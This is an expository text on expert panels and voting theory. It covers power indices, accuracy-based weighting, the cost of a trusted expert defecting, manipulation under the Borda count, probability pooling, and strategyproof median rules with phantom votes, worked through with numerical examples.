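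Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the Shapley–Shubik index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If members join the yes side one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose votes first give that side a majority. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the second member to join is always pivotal, so each member's index is ⅓.

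The two indices also differ on a panel where one expert has three of the seven votes (43%) and four others have one each. A majority is four votes, so the expert's votes decide the outcome unless the other four all vote the same way. That happens in two of the 16 ways the four can vote, which gives the expert a Banzhaf index of 14/16, or 87.5%. In the Shapley–Shubik orderings, the expert is pivotal when joining second, third or fourth, but not first or last, so the index is 60%.

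Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over the decision, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index was designed to estimate a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. In a panel of five equal members, each member's Shapley–Shubik index is ⅕ under both majority rule and unanimity. Each member's Banzhaf index falls from 6/16 under majority rule to 1/16 under unanimity, because one vote then changes the outcome only if the other four members all vote yes. The Banzhaf index is therefore the better measure of how often one expert can change a decision.

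The weakness of the Banzhaf index is its assumption that people vote as if by tossing a coin. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, used the index to calculate that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power in presidential elections of a citizen elsewhere. He defended the assumption by arguing that nobody can say in advance which combinations of votes will occur most often. Gelman and colleagues tested it against American and European election results and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, the chance of casting a decisive vote would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the election data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the index overstates the power of voters in large states.

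The same correction applies to expert panels, because experts should be right more often than chance. If the four single-vote experts are each right 70% of the time, they are unanimous with probability 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.2482. The expert with three votes is then pivotal 75.2% of the time instead of 87.5%. An organisation with voting records can avoid the assumption by counting how often each expert's vote would have changed the decision.

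### The most accurate weights

The standard formula for weighting experts by accuracy comes from *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. An expert who is right with probability *p* should have a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right.

The formula follows from asking which answer better explains the votes. Suppose experts 1 and 2 vote yes and expert 3 votes no. If yes is right, the probability of these votes is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃). If no is right, it is (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × *p*₃. When both answers were equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the panel should pick the answer with the higher probability. It should therefore choose yes if

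*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) > *p*₃/(1 − *p*₃)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so yes wins if the yes voters' weights add up to more than the no voters' weights. The same argument works for any number of experts.

| Expert's accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (natural logarithm) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

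Only the ratios between weights matter. An expert who is right 95% of the time gets about three and a half times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time. If one answer was more likely beforehand, the panel adds the logarithm of that answer's odds to the total weight of the votes for it. Berend and Kontorovich therefore regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption (*Consistency of weighted majority votes*, 2013).

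Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives an example in which two experts are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the better experts gives 90% accuracy, an equal vote gives 87.7%, and an optimally weighted vote gives 92.7%. Under the optimal weights, the two better experts decide the matter when they agree, and when they disagree their votes cancel out and the other three break the tie.

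An expert who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the panel counts the vote toward the opposite answer. Romaniega Sancho considers this a problem in real elections and proposes weights between 1 and a fixed maximum, so that every voter keeps at least one vote.

Panels have to estimate accuracy from past decisions, and a short record can produce absurd weights. An expert who has been right on all three past questions has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which never exceeds ½. They show that no single rule for using such records is best for every set of true accuracies. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) instead learns the weights while the panel works. Its experts are language models that answer questions on mathematics, common sense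 and short texts.

### What the weights cost if the trusted expert turns

Now suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time. The optimal weights are log(19) = 2.944 for the first expert and log(7/3) = 0.847 for each of the others. Together, the four others have a weight of 3.389, enough to outvote the first expert, but any three of them fall short. Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would therefore always give the same decision.

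If the expert is honest, the panel is right when the expert is right and at least one other member agrees, which has probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.3⁴) = 0.9423, or when the expert is wrong and all four others are right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.7⁴ = 0.0120. Together, these give the panel an accuracy of 95.4%. If the expert always votes wrongly, the panel is right only when all four others are right, which happens 24.0% of the time.

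Under equal weights, the trusted expert decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly. The committee's accuracy is 0.6517 + 0.2646 × 0.95 = 0.9031 if the expert is honest, and 0.6517 if not.

| Weights | Expert honest | Expert always votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for honest experts | 95.4% | 24.0% |
| Equal | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| Advantage of optimal weights | +5.1 points | −41.2 points |

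Let *q* be the probability that the trusted expert betrays the panel in this way. The two sets of weights are equally accurate when (1 − *q*) × 5.12 = *q* × 41.16, which gives *q* = 5.12/46.28, or about 11.1%. Above that, equal weights are more accurate.

The weight formula gives the same answer. After allowing for betrayal, the expert's probability of being right is 0.95 × (1 − *q*), and the weight should depend on that lower figure. If each of the others has one vote, giving the expert any weight below 2 produces the same decisions as an equal vote. Any weight between 2 and 4 lets the expert win unless all four others disagree, and any weight above 4 lets the expert decide alone. The formula gives a weight of exactly 2 when the expert's odds of being right are (7/3)² = 5.44, an accuracy of 84.5%. Setting 0.95 × (1 − *q*) equal to 0.845 gives *q* = 11.1%.

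With these thresholds, a modest cap on weights may achieve nothing. Cutting the trusted expert from 3.5 votes to 2.5 changes no decision. Berend and Kontorovich's less unequal weights, 0.45 and 0.20, don't help either, because their ratio is 2.25, still above two. Only reducing the expert's weight below two votes gives this panel any protection, and the rule is then simple majority.

A larger panel does not change the break-even point either. With ten colleagues instead of four, each right 70% of the time, equal weights still become better when the chance of betrayal reaches 11.1%. The loss from betrayal does change, with the panel's accuracy falling from 97.2% to 65.0% under the optimal weights and from 94.8% to 85.0% under equal ones.

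Having a second trusted expert helps much more. In Romaniega Sancho's panel, if one of the two 90%-accurate experts always votes wrongly, the panel's accuracy falls to 58.3% under the optimal weights and 60.5% under equal ones. The difference is small because the honest expert's vote usually cancels the dishonest expert's and leaves the decision to the other three. The optimal weights are more accurate than equal ones until the chance of this betrayal reaches about 70%. But if both trusted experts always vote wrongly, the weighted panel is never right, while the equal vote is right 21.6% of the time.

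Estimating *q* is the hard part, because an expert can vote honestly for years and then cheat on the one decision that matters. Extra weight may also raise *q*, since an expert who is pivotal 75% of the time is a more attractive target for bribery than one who is pivotal 26% of the time. An organisation that can't be confident the risk of betrayal is below 10% has little reason to give one expert this much weight.

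### Choosing among three or more options

With two options and no negative weights, an expert never gains by voting for the option they like less, since switching to it can only help it win. For three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes gives some voter a reason to misreport their ranking.

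A proof by Barberà and Peleg starts with two voters and a strategyproof rule. The first voter's ballot determines which options the second voter can bring about, and the second always gets the one they like best. This set of options depends only on the first voter's favourite.

Suppose the first voter's favourite is X, and the menu contains X and Y but not Z. If the second voter ranks Z first and Y second, Y wins. But if the first voter had also ranked Z first, Z would have won, because a strategyproof rule must choose an option that both voters rank first if that option can ever win. A first voter who prefers Z to Y would therefore gain by lying, and the rule would not be strategyproof. So the menu must contain either one option or all of them. A further step shows that the menu is of the same kind whatever the first voter's favourite is. If it always has one option, the first voter is a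 dictator, and if it always has every option, the second voter is.

The theorem doesn't rule out the median, because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings, such as a low budget first, a high one second and a medium one last.

The Borda count provides an example of such a manipulation. With three options, each ballot gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the third. Suppose three experts rank the options B, A, C, a fourth ranks them A, C, B, and ties go to B. Before the fifth expert votes, B has 6 points, A has 5 and C has 1. The fifth expert's honest ranking is A, B, C.

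| Fifth expert's ballot | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 7 | 7 | 1 | B, on the tie rule |
| A, C, B | 7 | 6 | 2 | A |
| B, A, C | 6 | 8 | 1 | B |
| B, C, A | 5 | 8 | 2 | B |
| C, A, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | B, on the tie rule |
| C, B, A | 5 | 7 | 3 | B |

The expert can get A only by ranking B last, below an option the expert likes less. Nobody could spot the lie from the ballots, because the fourth expert submitted the same ranking and may have meant it. The lie also defeats B, the first choice of three of the five experts. If the panel had counted only first choices, B would have won by three votes to two, and the fifth expert could not have changed the result. By Berker and colleagues' measure, the lie is worth one extra vote, because adding a second copy of the expert's honest ballot would also have made A win, by 9 points to 8.

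### Influence in weighted committees with several options

The Banzhaf index covers only yes/no votes. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, extend it to committees whose members rank several candidates. They treat all combinations of rankings as equally likely and calculate the probability that replacing one member's ranking with a different one at random changes the winner. They then divide this by the same probability for a dictator. The resulting measure of influence runs from 0 for a member who can never change the winner to 1 for a dictator, and with two candidates it equals the Banzhaf index.

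In one example, a hiring committee has three groups of 6, 5 and 3 members, and each group votes as a bloc. With two candidates, any two groups have a majority, so each group has an influence of 0.5. With three candidates, a group's influence depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Group of 6 | Group of 5 | Group of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices wins | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two if nobody has a majority | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
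| Borda count | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Copeland: most head-to-head wins | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Schulze: head-to-head wins, taking margins into account | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Copeland's rule gives the groups equal influence because any two of them can settle every head-to-head contest. The Borda count adds up points, so each extra member adds to a group's influence, and the smallest group has about half the influence of the largest. Under plurality, the largest group gains influence as the number of candidates grows, because the other two groups are less likely to agree on one. With five candidates, the largest group's influence rises to 0.80 and the other groups' influence falls to 0.32.

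Kurz and colleagues also examined the International Monetary Fund, whose 24-member Executive Board elects a managing director from a shortlist of up to three. The Fund's rules require a majority of the votes cast, but the Fund did not explain what that means with three candidates, even when the researchers asked. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, 2.7 times Japan's share, and under plurality it has an influence of 0.70, about 3.5 times Japan's. A random change in the American ranking would alter the winner about 56% of the time. A runoff would lower American influence to 0.67 and raise that of every other member.

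These figures assume that all rankings are equally likely, which Kurz and colleagues concede has limited empirical support, and that everyone else votes honestly. Because the index counts every change of ballot that alters the winner, whether or not the member benefits, it is closer to measuring how often a member could change the outcome than how far a strategic member would shift it. In the Borda example, the fifth expert can switch from one ballot to another in 30 ways, and ten of these change the winner. Five of the ten replace A with B, which that expert would never want.

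## Combining probabilities and answers to linked questions

Experts often give a probability instead of a score or a vote. A panel can combine probabilities with a linear pool, which averages them, or with a logarithmic pool, which averages their log-odds and converts the average back into a probability. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 0.6, for example, has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.405.

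### One expert's reach under each pool

The linear pool averages probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so one of five equally weighted experts can shift the result by at most 0.2. The logarithmic pool averages log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so one expert can shift the result much further.

Suppose all five experts believe the probability is 0.6, but the fifth wants the combined probability to be as high as possible. If that expert reports 0.999, which has log-odds of 6.907, the average log-odds are (4 × 0.405 + 6.907)/5 = 1.71. This corresponds to odds of 5.5, or a probability of 0.85. The table gives the result for other reports.

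| Fifth expert's report | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.999999 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Small lies move the two pools by about the same amount. Raising the report from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.002 to the result under either pool. The pools differ when reports are near 0 or 1, where exaggeration is also hardest to detect. Few people could tell whether a colleague's true belief is 0.999 or 0.999999, but reporting 0.999999 instead of 0.999 adds another 0.11 to the logarithmic pool's result.

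An extreme report usually moves the logarithmic pool less when the panel is larger. If one of fifty experts reports 0.999999, the pool rises only from 0.60 to 0.66. But if an expert reports exactly 1, the result is 1 however many colleagues disagree, unless one of them reports exactly 0, in which case the result is undefined.

The logarithmic pool also helps an expert who only wants the panel's probability to match their own. If the fifth expert believes the probability is 0.7, even a report of 1 raises the linear pool only to 0.68, while a report of 0.93 is enough to bring the logarithmic pool to 0.70.

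Panels use the logarithmic pool despite this because it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are combined. Suppose two experts believe 0.2 and 0.8, and then both learn something that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, which doubles each expert's odds. A linear pool gives 0.67 if the panel averages before updating, but 0.61 if the experts update before averaging. The logarithmic pool gives 0.67 either way. Statisticians call a pool with this property externally Bayesian.

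When a question has three or more possible outcomes, a continuous, externally Bayesian pool that treats experts alike cannot be strategyproof if experts measure how close the result is to their own view by the logarithms of probability ratios. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026), a preprint mainly about pricing formulas for cryptocurrency exchanges, proves this. An externally Bayesian pool has to average the experts' log-ratios, and such an average is strategyproof only if it gives one expert all the weight.

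The conflict disappears for a yes/no question, where Feys finds that medians with phantom votes can be both fair and strategyproof. The ordinary median of an odd-sized panel also updates consistently, because new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor and leaves the same expert in the middle.

### Capping extreme reports

A panel that wants to keep the logarithmic pool can cap the reports, for example by counting anything above 0.99 as 0.99 and anything below 0.01 as 0.01. The next table shows how far the fifth expert can move the pooled probability when the other four report 0.6.

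| Reports allowed | Lowest result | Highest result | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 0.999999 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Linear pool, no cap | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

To bring the reach down to about that of the linear pool, the panel needs a cap as tight as 0.9.

The cap distorts the result when honest experts have good reason to be nearly certain. If all five members of a dam-safety panel correctly put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, a cap at 0.01 makes the panel report 1 in 100, which is ten times too high. A cap therefore suits questions on which nobody could honestly be that sure, such as next year's election, but not estimates of rare disasters. Updating is also no longer consistent once a report hits the cap, because further evidence no longer changes the report.

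Capping also doesn't prevent moderate lies. The expert who wanted 0.70 can still report 0.93 under a cap of 0.95. The median avoids both problems here, though one expert can still move it easily when the panel is split.

### When a group acts on an averaged probability

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, examine what experts report when the group will act on their pooled probabilities. In their model, a group divides its money between investments that each pay out in only one state of the world. Everyone wants the group to be richer and has the same attitude to risk, represented by a logarithmic utility function. With two states and equal prices, an expert who believes the first state has probability *p* wants the group to put a share *p* of its money on it. The group uses the pooled probability as that share, so each expert wants the pooled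 probability to equal their own belief.

The experts exaggerate under the linear pool. Suppose five experts believe 0.1, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, and know one another's beliefs. In equilibrium, the first two report 0, the middle one reports 0.75 and the last two report 1, which makes the average 0.55. Four of the five experts therefore appear certain, although none of them is.

The pooled probability is reasonable. Chambers and colleagues prove that with two states it always equals the median of the true beliefs and *n* − 1 evenly spaced phantom votes, here 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A panel could get the same probability from honest reports by using that median as its pooling rule.

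With three states, the exaggeration can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one expert gives the states probabilities of ½, ½ and 0, and the other gives 0, ½ and ½. If both report honestly, the average is ¼, ½ and ¼. In equilibrium, each shifts probability towards the state that the other thinks impossible, and the average becomes ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. Both experts prefer the honest average, but each would gain by exaggerating if the other were honest.

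The paper also gives a test that every strategyproof rule must pass in this setting. If any experts move their beliefs towards the panel's result, that result must stay the same. The linear pool fails this test. Reports of 0.2 and 0.6 average 0.4, but if the first expert moves to 0.4, the average becomes 0.5. The geometric median, which is the distribution with the smallest total distance from the reported ones, passes when the panel has an odd number of experts. A rule that passes may still not be strategyproof, and the paper leaves open whether any attractive strategyproof rule exists for three or more states.

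### Level-strategyproof rules for ordered outcomes

More is possible when the outcomes have a natural order, such as the sizes of a volcanic eruption. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) studies panels whose experts report probability distributions over such outcomes. It focuses on forecasts of events too distant or too serious for the panel to wait for the outcome and pay its experts for accuracy.

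Suppose three experts assess a restless volcano.

| | No eruption | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Median of each column | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Linear pool | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Middlemost-cumulative | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Proportional-cumulative | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Taking the median of each column doesn't work, because the three medians add up to only 0.7. Laraki and Varloot instead combine cumulative probabilities, the chances that the outcome is at or below each level. Their middlemost-cumulative rule takes the median at each level. The experts' probabilities of no eruption are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with a median of 0.2. Their probabilities of at most a minor eruption are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with a median of 0.8. Subtracting the first median from the second gives a probability of 0.6 for a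 minor eruption, which leaves 0.2 for a major one. The proportional-cumulative rule also adds evenly spaced phantom votes at every level, in this case ⅓ and ⅔.

A rule is level-strategyproof if no expert can bring any of the panel's cumulative probabilities closer to their own by misreporting. Both cumulative rules have this property. If expert C reports that a major eruption is certain, the linear pool's probability of a major eruption rises from 0.30 to 0.43, but the results of both cumulative rules stay the same. The property protects decisions that depend on a threshold, such as evacuating a town if the chance of a major eruption exceeds 25%.

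Laraki and Varloot prove that the level-strategyproof rules that treat experts alike are exactly those that take a median with *n* + 1 phantom votes at each level. The phantoms may differ between levels but can't fall as the level rises, and the result at the highest level must be 1.

Designers may also want certainty preservation, which means that if every expert considers an event impossible, so does the panel. This requires the same phantoms at every level, with one fixed at 0 and one at 1. Many rules still qualify, including both in the table. Dictatorship becomes the only option only under stronger demands. One is that the panel's probability of every event, including "a minor eruption", depend only on the experts' probabilities of that event. Another, when there are at least four outcomes, is that the rule both preserve certainty and be strategyproof for experts who judge closeness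 by adding up the differences across outcomes.

The two rules treat minority opinions differently. If two experts are certain that there will be no eruption and one is certain of a major eruption, the middlemost-cumulative rule gives a major eruption zero probability, while the proportional-cumulative rule gives it ⅓. The proportional-cumulative rule is the only level-strategyproof rule that returns the plain average whenever each expert is certain of one outcome. But it can give zero probability to a range of outcomes that every expert considers possible.

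A level-strategyproof rule can still let one expert shift the panel's result a long way. For example, if the panel uses the lowest cumulative probability given at each level, its result always follows the most worried expert, so any expert who wants a high estimate can make the panel report a major eruption as certain.

The property also does not protect the probability of an outcome in the middle of the scale. Suppose expert A cares only about the chance of a minor eruption and wants the panel to report 0.2 instead of the middlemost rule's 0.6. If A reports 0.4 for no eruption, 0 for a minor one and 0.6 for a major one, the median cumulative probabilities become 0.2 and 0.4, so the panel gives a minor eruption 0.2. The panel's probability of a major eruption rises from 0.2 to 0.6, although A believes it is 0.1.

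Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, show that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only dictatorship meets two requirements. The first is that no expert can move the panel's probability of any event towards their own by misreporting. The second is that the panel adopts any distribution on which all the experts agree.

The proof first shows that the panel's probability of an event can depend only on the experts' probabilities of that event. Otherwise, an expert could sometimes influence it by misreporting their probability of another event. A theorem from the early 1980s shows that if the panel must also respect unanimous opinions, its probability must be a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Non-manipulability also requires the result to stay the same when an expert changes their report to match the panel's probability.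 A weighted average meets that condition only if one expert has all the weight.

### Linked questions with contradictory answers

Similar problems arise when a panel answers several questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Dietrich and List (2026) give the example of three experts who forecast a country's productivity, employment and GDP. GDP is productivity multiplied by employment, and each expert's forecasts satisfy this equation.

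| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

The medians are inconsistent, because 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. The means are also inconsistent, since multiplying the first two gives 3,090 billion.

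Dietrich and List say that an expert can manipulate a question if misreporting on that question or any other would bring the panel's answer closer to the expert's own, with everyone else's reports held fixed.

Their theorem concerns sets of questions with contradictions that appear only when at least three answers are put together. The forecasts are such a case, since any two of the figures can be true together, but the third then has to match. For these questions, no non-manipulable rule can do all of the following:

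- accept any reports that are consistent in themselves
- always give consistent answers
- treat all experts alike
- treat rival sets of answers alike, so that if a group of experts prevails when it supports one set against another, it also prevails when the two sides swap.

The proof again starts from the fact that a rule experts cannot manipulate must decide each question separately. Taking the median answer to each question does this, but the medians can contradict one another. Any method of reconciling them makes the answer to one question depend on reports about another, which an expert can exploit.

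### Changing one answer by misreporting another

The most natural way to reconcile the figures is to treat some questions as premises, take the median answer to each, and calculate the other answers from those medians. With productivity and employment as the premises, the panel's GDP forecast is 2,756 billion euros.

Expert 1 believes that GDP will be 2,900 billion. If this expert reports employment of 27.36 million instead of 25 million, that report becomes the median for employment and brings the GDP forecast to 2,900 billion. Expert 2, who believes that GDP will be 3,393 billion, can report productivity of 116 thousand instead of 87 thousand, which raises the median productivity to 116 thousand and the GDP forecast to 3,016 billion.

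Both lies move the panel's answer on a premise further from what the expert believes. Expert 1 thinks the panel's figure of 26 million workers is already too high, and the lie raises it further. An expert who cares equally about every answer might therefore stay honest, but one who cares only about GDP, perhaps because a budget depends on it, would lie.

Calculating GDP from the premises also lets each expert shift the result further than taking the median of their GDP forecasts would, because an expert can push both premises in the same direction.

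| | Reach on GDP, direct median (billion euros) | Reach on GDP, calculated from premises (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 637 | 1,872 |
| Expert 2 | 144 | 366 |
| Expert 3 | 493 | 2,349 |

The same thing happens with yes/no questions. Suppose a panel funds a project only if its method is sound and its budget is realistic. One expert says yes to both, a second accepts only the method, and a third accepts only the budget. Each premise wins by two votes to one, so the panel funds the project, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If the second expert falsely says that the method is unsound, that premise fails and the project gets no money. A direct vote on funding would have rejected the project without any lie, but the panel would then have refused the grant even though a majority accepted the method and a majority accepted the budget.

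### Which condition to give up

Dietrich and List consider two solutions. The first is to use medians only when any expert who gives a higher figure than a colleague on one question gives at least as high a figure on the others. The medians are then all one expert's answers, which are consistent. But a designer can't make experts' answers meet this condition. The forecasts above don't meet it, because expert 2 is lowest on productivity and highest on employment.

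The premise-based method keeps the answers consistent and prevents manipulation of the premises, but not of the answers calculated from them. The result also depends on which questions the panel treats as premises, and there may be no obvious choice in a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

Some yes/no panels could instead use a rule that treats yes and no differently. If the funding panel requires unanimity for a yes on each question, its answers are always consistent, because everyone accepts the project exactly when everyone accepts both the method and the budget. No expert can gain by lying about a question, but any one of them can block the project. Taking the lowest forecast for each quantity, the equivalent rule for forecasts, does not give consistent results, since the lowest productivity times the lowest employment is 2,175 billion euros and the lowest GDP forecast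 is 2,756 billion.

Consistency is the condition most panels can give up with the least harm, provided that only one of the answers determines the decision. If a budget depends on GDP, the panel can take the median of the GDP forecasts and publish the other medians as background, with a note that they may not multiply to the GDP figure. An expert who wants the panel to match their own GDP forecast then has no reason to lie on any question. Dietrich and List also show that contradictions between medians become rarer as a panel grows, if its members judge independently and are competent on every question, though they call these assumptions very unrealistic.

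When an organisation needs a full set of consistent figures, as a finance ministry does for its economic model, it does better to give up protecting the calculated answers from manipulation. It should then choose as premises the questions that are easiest to check against outside evidence, because an expert can manipulate the GDP forecast only by misreporting productivity or employment.

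## When every expert on the panel is strategic

In an example from Louis and colleagues, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, five experts prefer results of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. Suppose these are also their honest estimates. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 39. If only the expert who prefers 65 is strategic, they report 100 and the mean rises to 46. If all five are strategic, the three who prefer low results report 0, the other two report 100, and the mean is 40.

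All five reports are then false, but the result is only one point from what honest reports would give. Under the mean, the effects of the false reports add up, and here they nearly cancel out.

| Preferred result | Strategic report | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | 0 | −3 |
| 25 | 0 | −5 |
| 65 | 100 | +7 |
| 85 | 100 | +3 |
| All five | | +1 |

The effects cancel only because the experts push the score in opposite directions. If all five wanted the highest possible score regardless of the truth, they would all report 100 and the result would be 100.

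An expert who reports honestly when the others exaggerate gets a result further from their preference. If the expert who prefers 65 reports 65 while the others go to the ends of the scale, the mean is 33, instead of the 40 it would be if that expert exaggerated too. Exaggerating moves the mean seven points toward that expert's preference whether or not the others are honest, so each expert has a reason to do it, even though the mean ends up roughly where it would be if everyone were honest.

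### The average voting game

Renault and Trannoy analyse a weighted mean, assuming that every expert is strategic and knows what the others prefer. In equilibrium, each expert who wants a higher result reports 100 and each expert who wants a lower one reports 0. Only an expert who gets exactly the result they want may report something in between.

Renault and Trannoy (2003) prove in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that there is always exactly one equilibrium result. A higher result would need more weight behind reports of 100, but fewer experts would want to push it up.

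The panel's result can be found by going through the experts from the highest preferred result to the lowest and adding up their weights as percentages. The count stops when the total is at least as high as the next expert's preferred result, or when no experts are left. The panel's result is the total or the preferred result of the last expert counted, whichever is lower. In the example, the total is 20 after the expert who prefers 85 and 40 after the one who prefers 65. The next expert prefers 25, so the count stops and the result is 40. If four experts prefer 80, 60, 40 and 20, the count stops at 50. All four have lied, but the mean of their honest reports would also be 50.

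The same result can be written as a median:

result under the mean = median of the *n* preferred results and the first *n* − 1 running totals

With five equally weighted experts, the running totals are 20, 40, 60 and 80, the same evenly spaced phantom votes as for the averaged probabilities in the last section. Under the mean, however, the panel sees mostly 0s and 100s instead of five estimates.

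Unequal weights can move the strategic result away from the honest mean. Suppose the expert who prefers 65 has 40% of the weight and the others have 15% each. The honest weighted mean is 45.5. The running totals are now 15, 55, 70 and 85, and the strategic result is 55.

Renault and Trannoy see some support for their model in the French training tax, since most firms, especially small ones, give the whole tax to one school when they could divide it. But a firm that cared about only one school would do the same even if it weren't acting strategically.

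### How large the distortion can be

Renault and Trannoy also work out limits on the strategic bias. Write *m* for the honest mean and *y* for the strategic one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that

1 − √(1 − *m*) ≤ *y* ≤ √*m*

The upper limit holds because, when the equilibrium mean is *y*, only experts who prefer *y* or more report above 0. No report exceeds 1, so those experts must have at least a share *y* of the weight. Each of them prefers at least *y*, so the honest mean is at least *y* × *y*. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives the lower limit.

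The bias can be largest when the honest mean is 0.5. The strategic mean must then lie between 0.29 and 0.71, so the bias is at most about 0.21. For example, suppose seven of ten experts prefer 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other three prefer 0. The honest mean is 49. If all ten are strategic, the seven report 100, the three report 0, and the mean is 70, which is what the seven wanted. Renault and Trannoy state the limits for very large electorates, but the argument above works for a panel of any size.

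They compare this bias with the gap between the honest mean and the median, because a manipulable rule would be hard to defend if it gave results further from the average opinion than a strategyproof rule like the median. When the honest mean is 50 out of 100, the median can be anywhere on the scale. If 51 people want 100 and 49 want 0, the median is 100, while the mean is 51 whether they are strategic or not. For any honest mean between 25 and 75, the range of possible strategic means lies inside the range of possible medians.

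That comparison is for when nobody knows how opinions are distributed, and the median may do better in a particular case. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, 60% of the voters have preferred results spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the other 40% prefer exactly 40. The mean is 28 if everyone votes honestly and 40 if everyone votes strategically, while the median is 33. Strategic voting raises the mean because a voter who prefers 40 can exaggerate upwards by 60 points, while one who prefers 10 can exaggerate downwards by only 10.

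Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the votes people may cast, as Spain and Italy do when taxpayers assign part of their income tax to a church. In this example, a ceiling of about 48 on each vote would bring the strategic mean back to 28. But a designer would already have to know the voters' preferences to calculate that ceiling.

### Equilibrium under a trimmed mean

Louis and colleagues extend the analysis to panels with an odd number of experts that drop the *t* highest and *t* lowest reports. Nash equilibrium alone predicts almost nothing about these panels. If all five experts on a panel report 80, the panel drops any single report that differs, so no expert can change the result alone, however much they dislike it. The same is true if they all report any other number.

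The researchers therefore look for a strong equilibrium, in which no group of experts could change their reports together and all be better off. In the example, five reports of 80 fail this test because the experts who prefer 5, 15 and 25 could all report 0. Trimming would then leave 0, 0 and 80, and the result would fall to 26.7.

Every panel has exactly one strong-equilibrium result. It is the median of the *n* preferred results and *n* − 1 phantom votes, where

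phantom vote *j* = 100 × (*j* − *t*)/(*n* − 2*t*), for *j* from 1 to *n* − 1

Each phantom vote is the trimmed mean the panel would get if *j* experts reported 100 and the rest reported 0. After trimming, *j* − *t* of the remaining *n* − 2*t* reports would be 100, so the phantom vote is 100(*j* − *t*)/(*n* − 2*t*). Any value below 0 counts as 0, and any value above 100 counts as 100.

| Rule | Phantom votes | All honest | Only the expert who prefers 65 is strategic | All strategic |
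|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 39 | 46 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 35 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Median | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Experts who want a lower result report 0 and those who want a higher one report 100 under every degree of trimming short of the median. This contradicts the usual argument for trimming, that people will not bother to send extreme reports if the panel throws them away.

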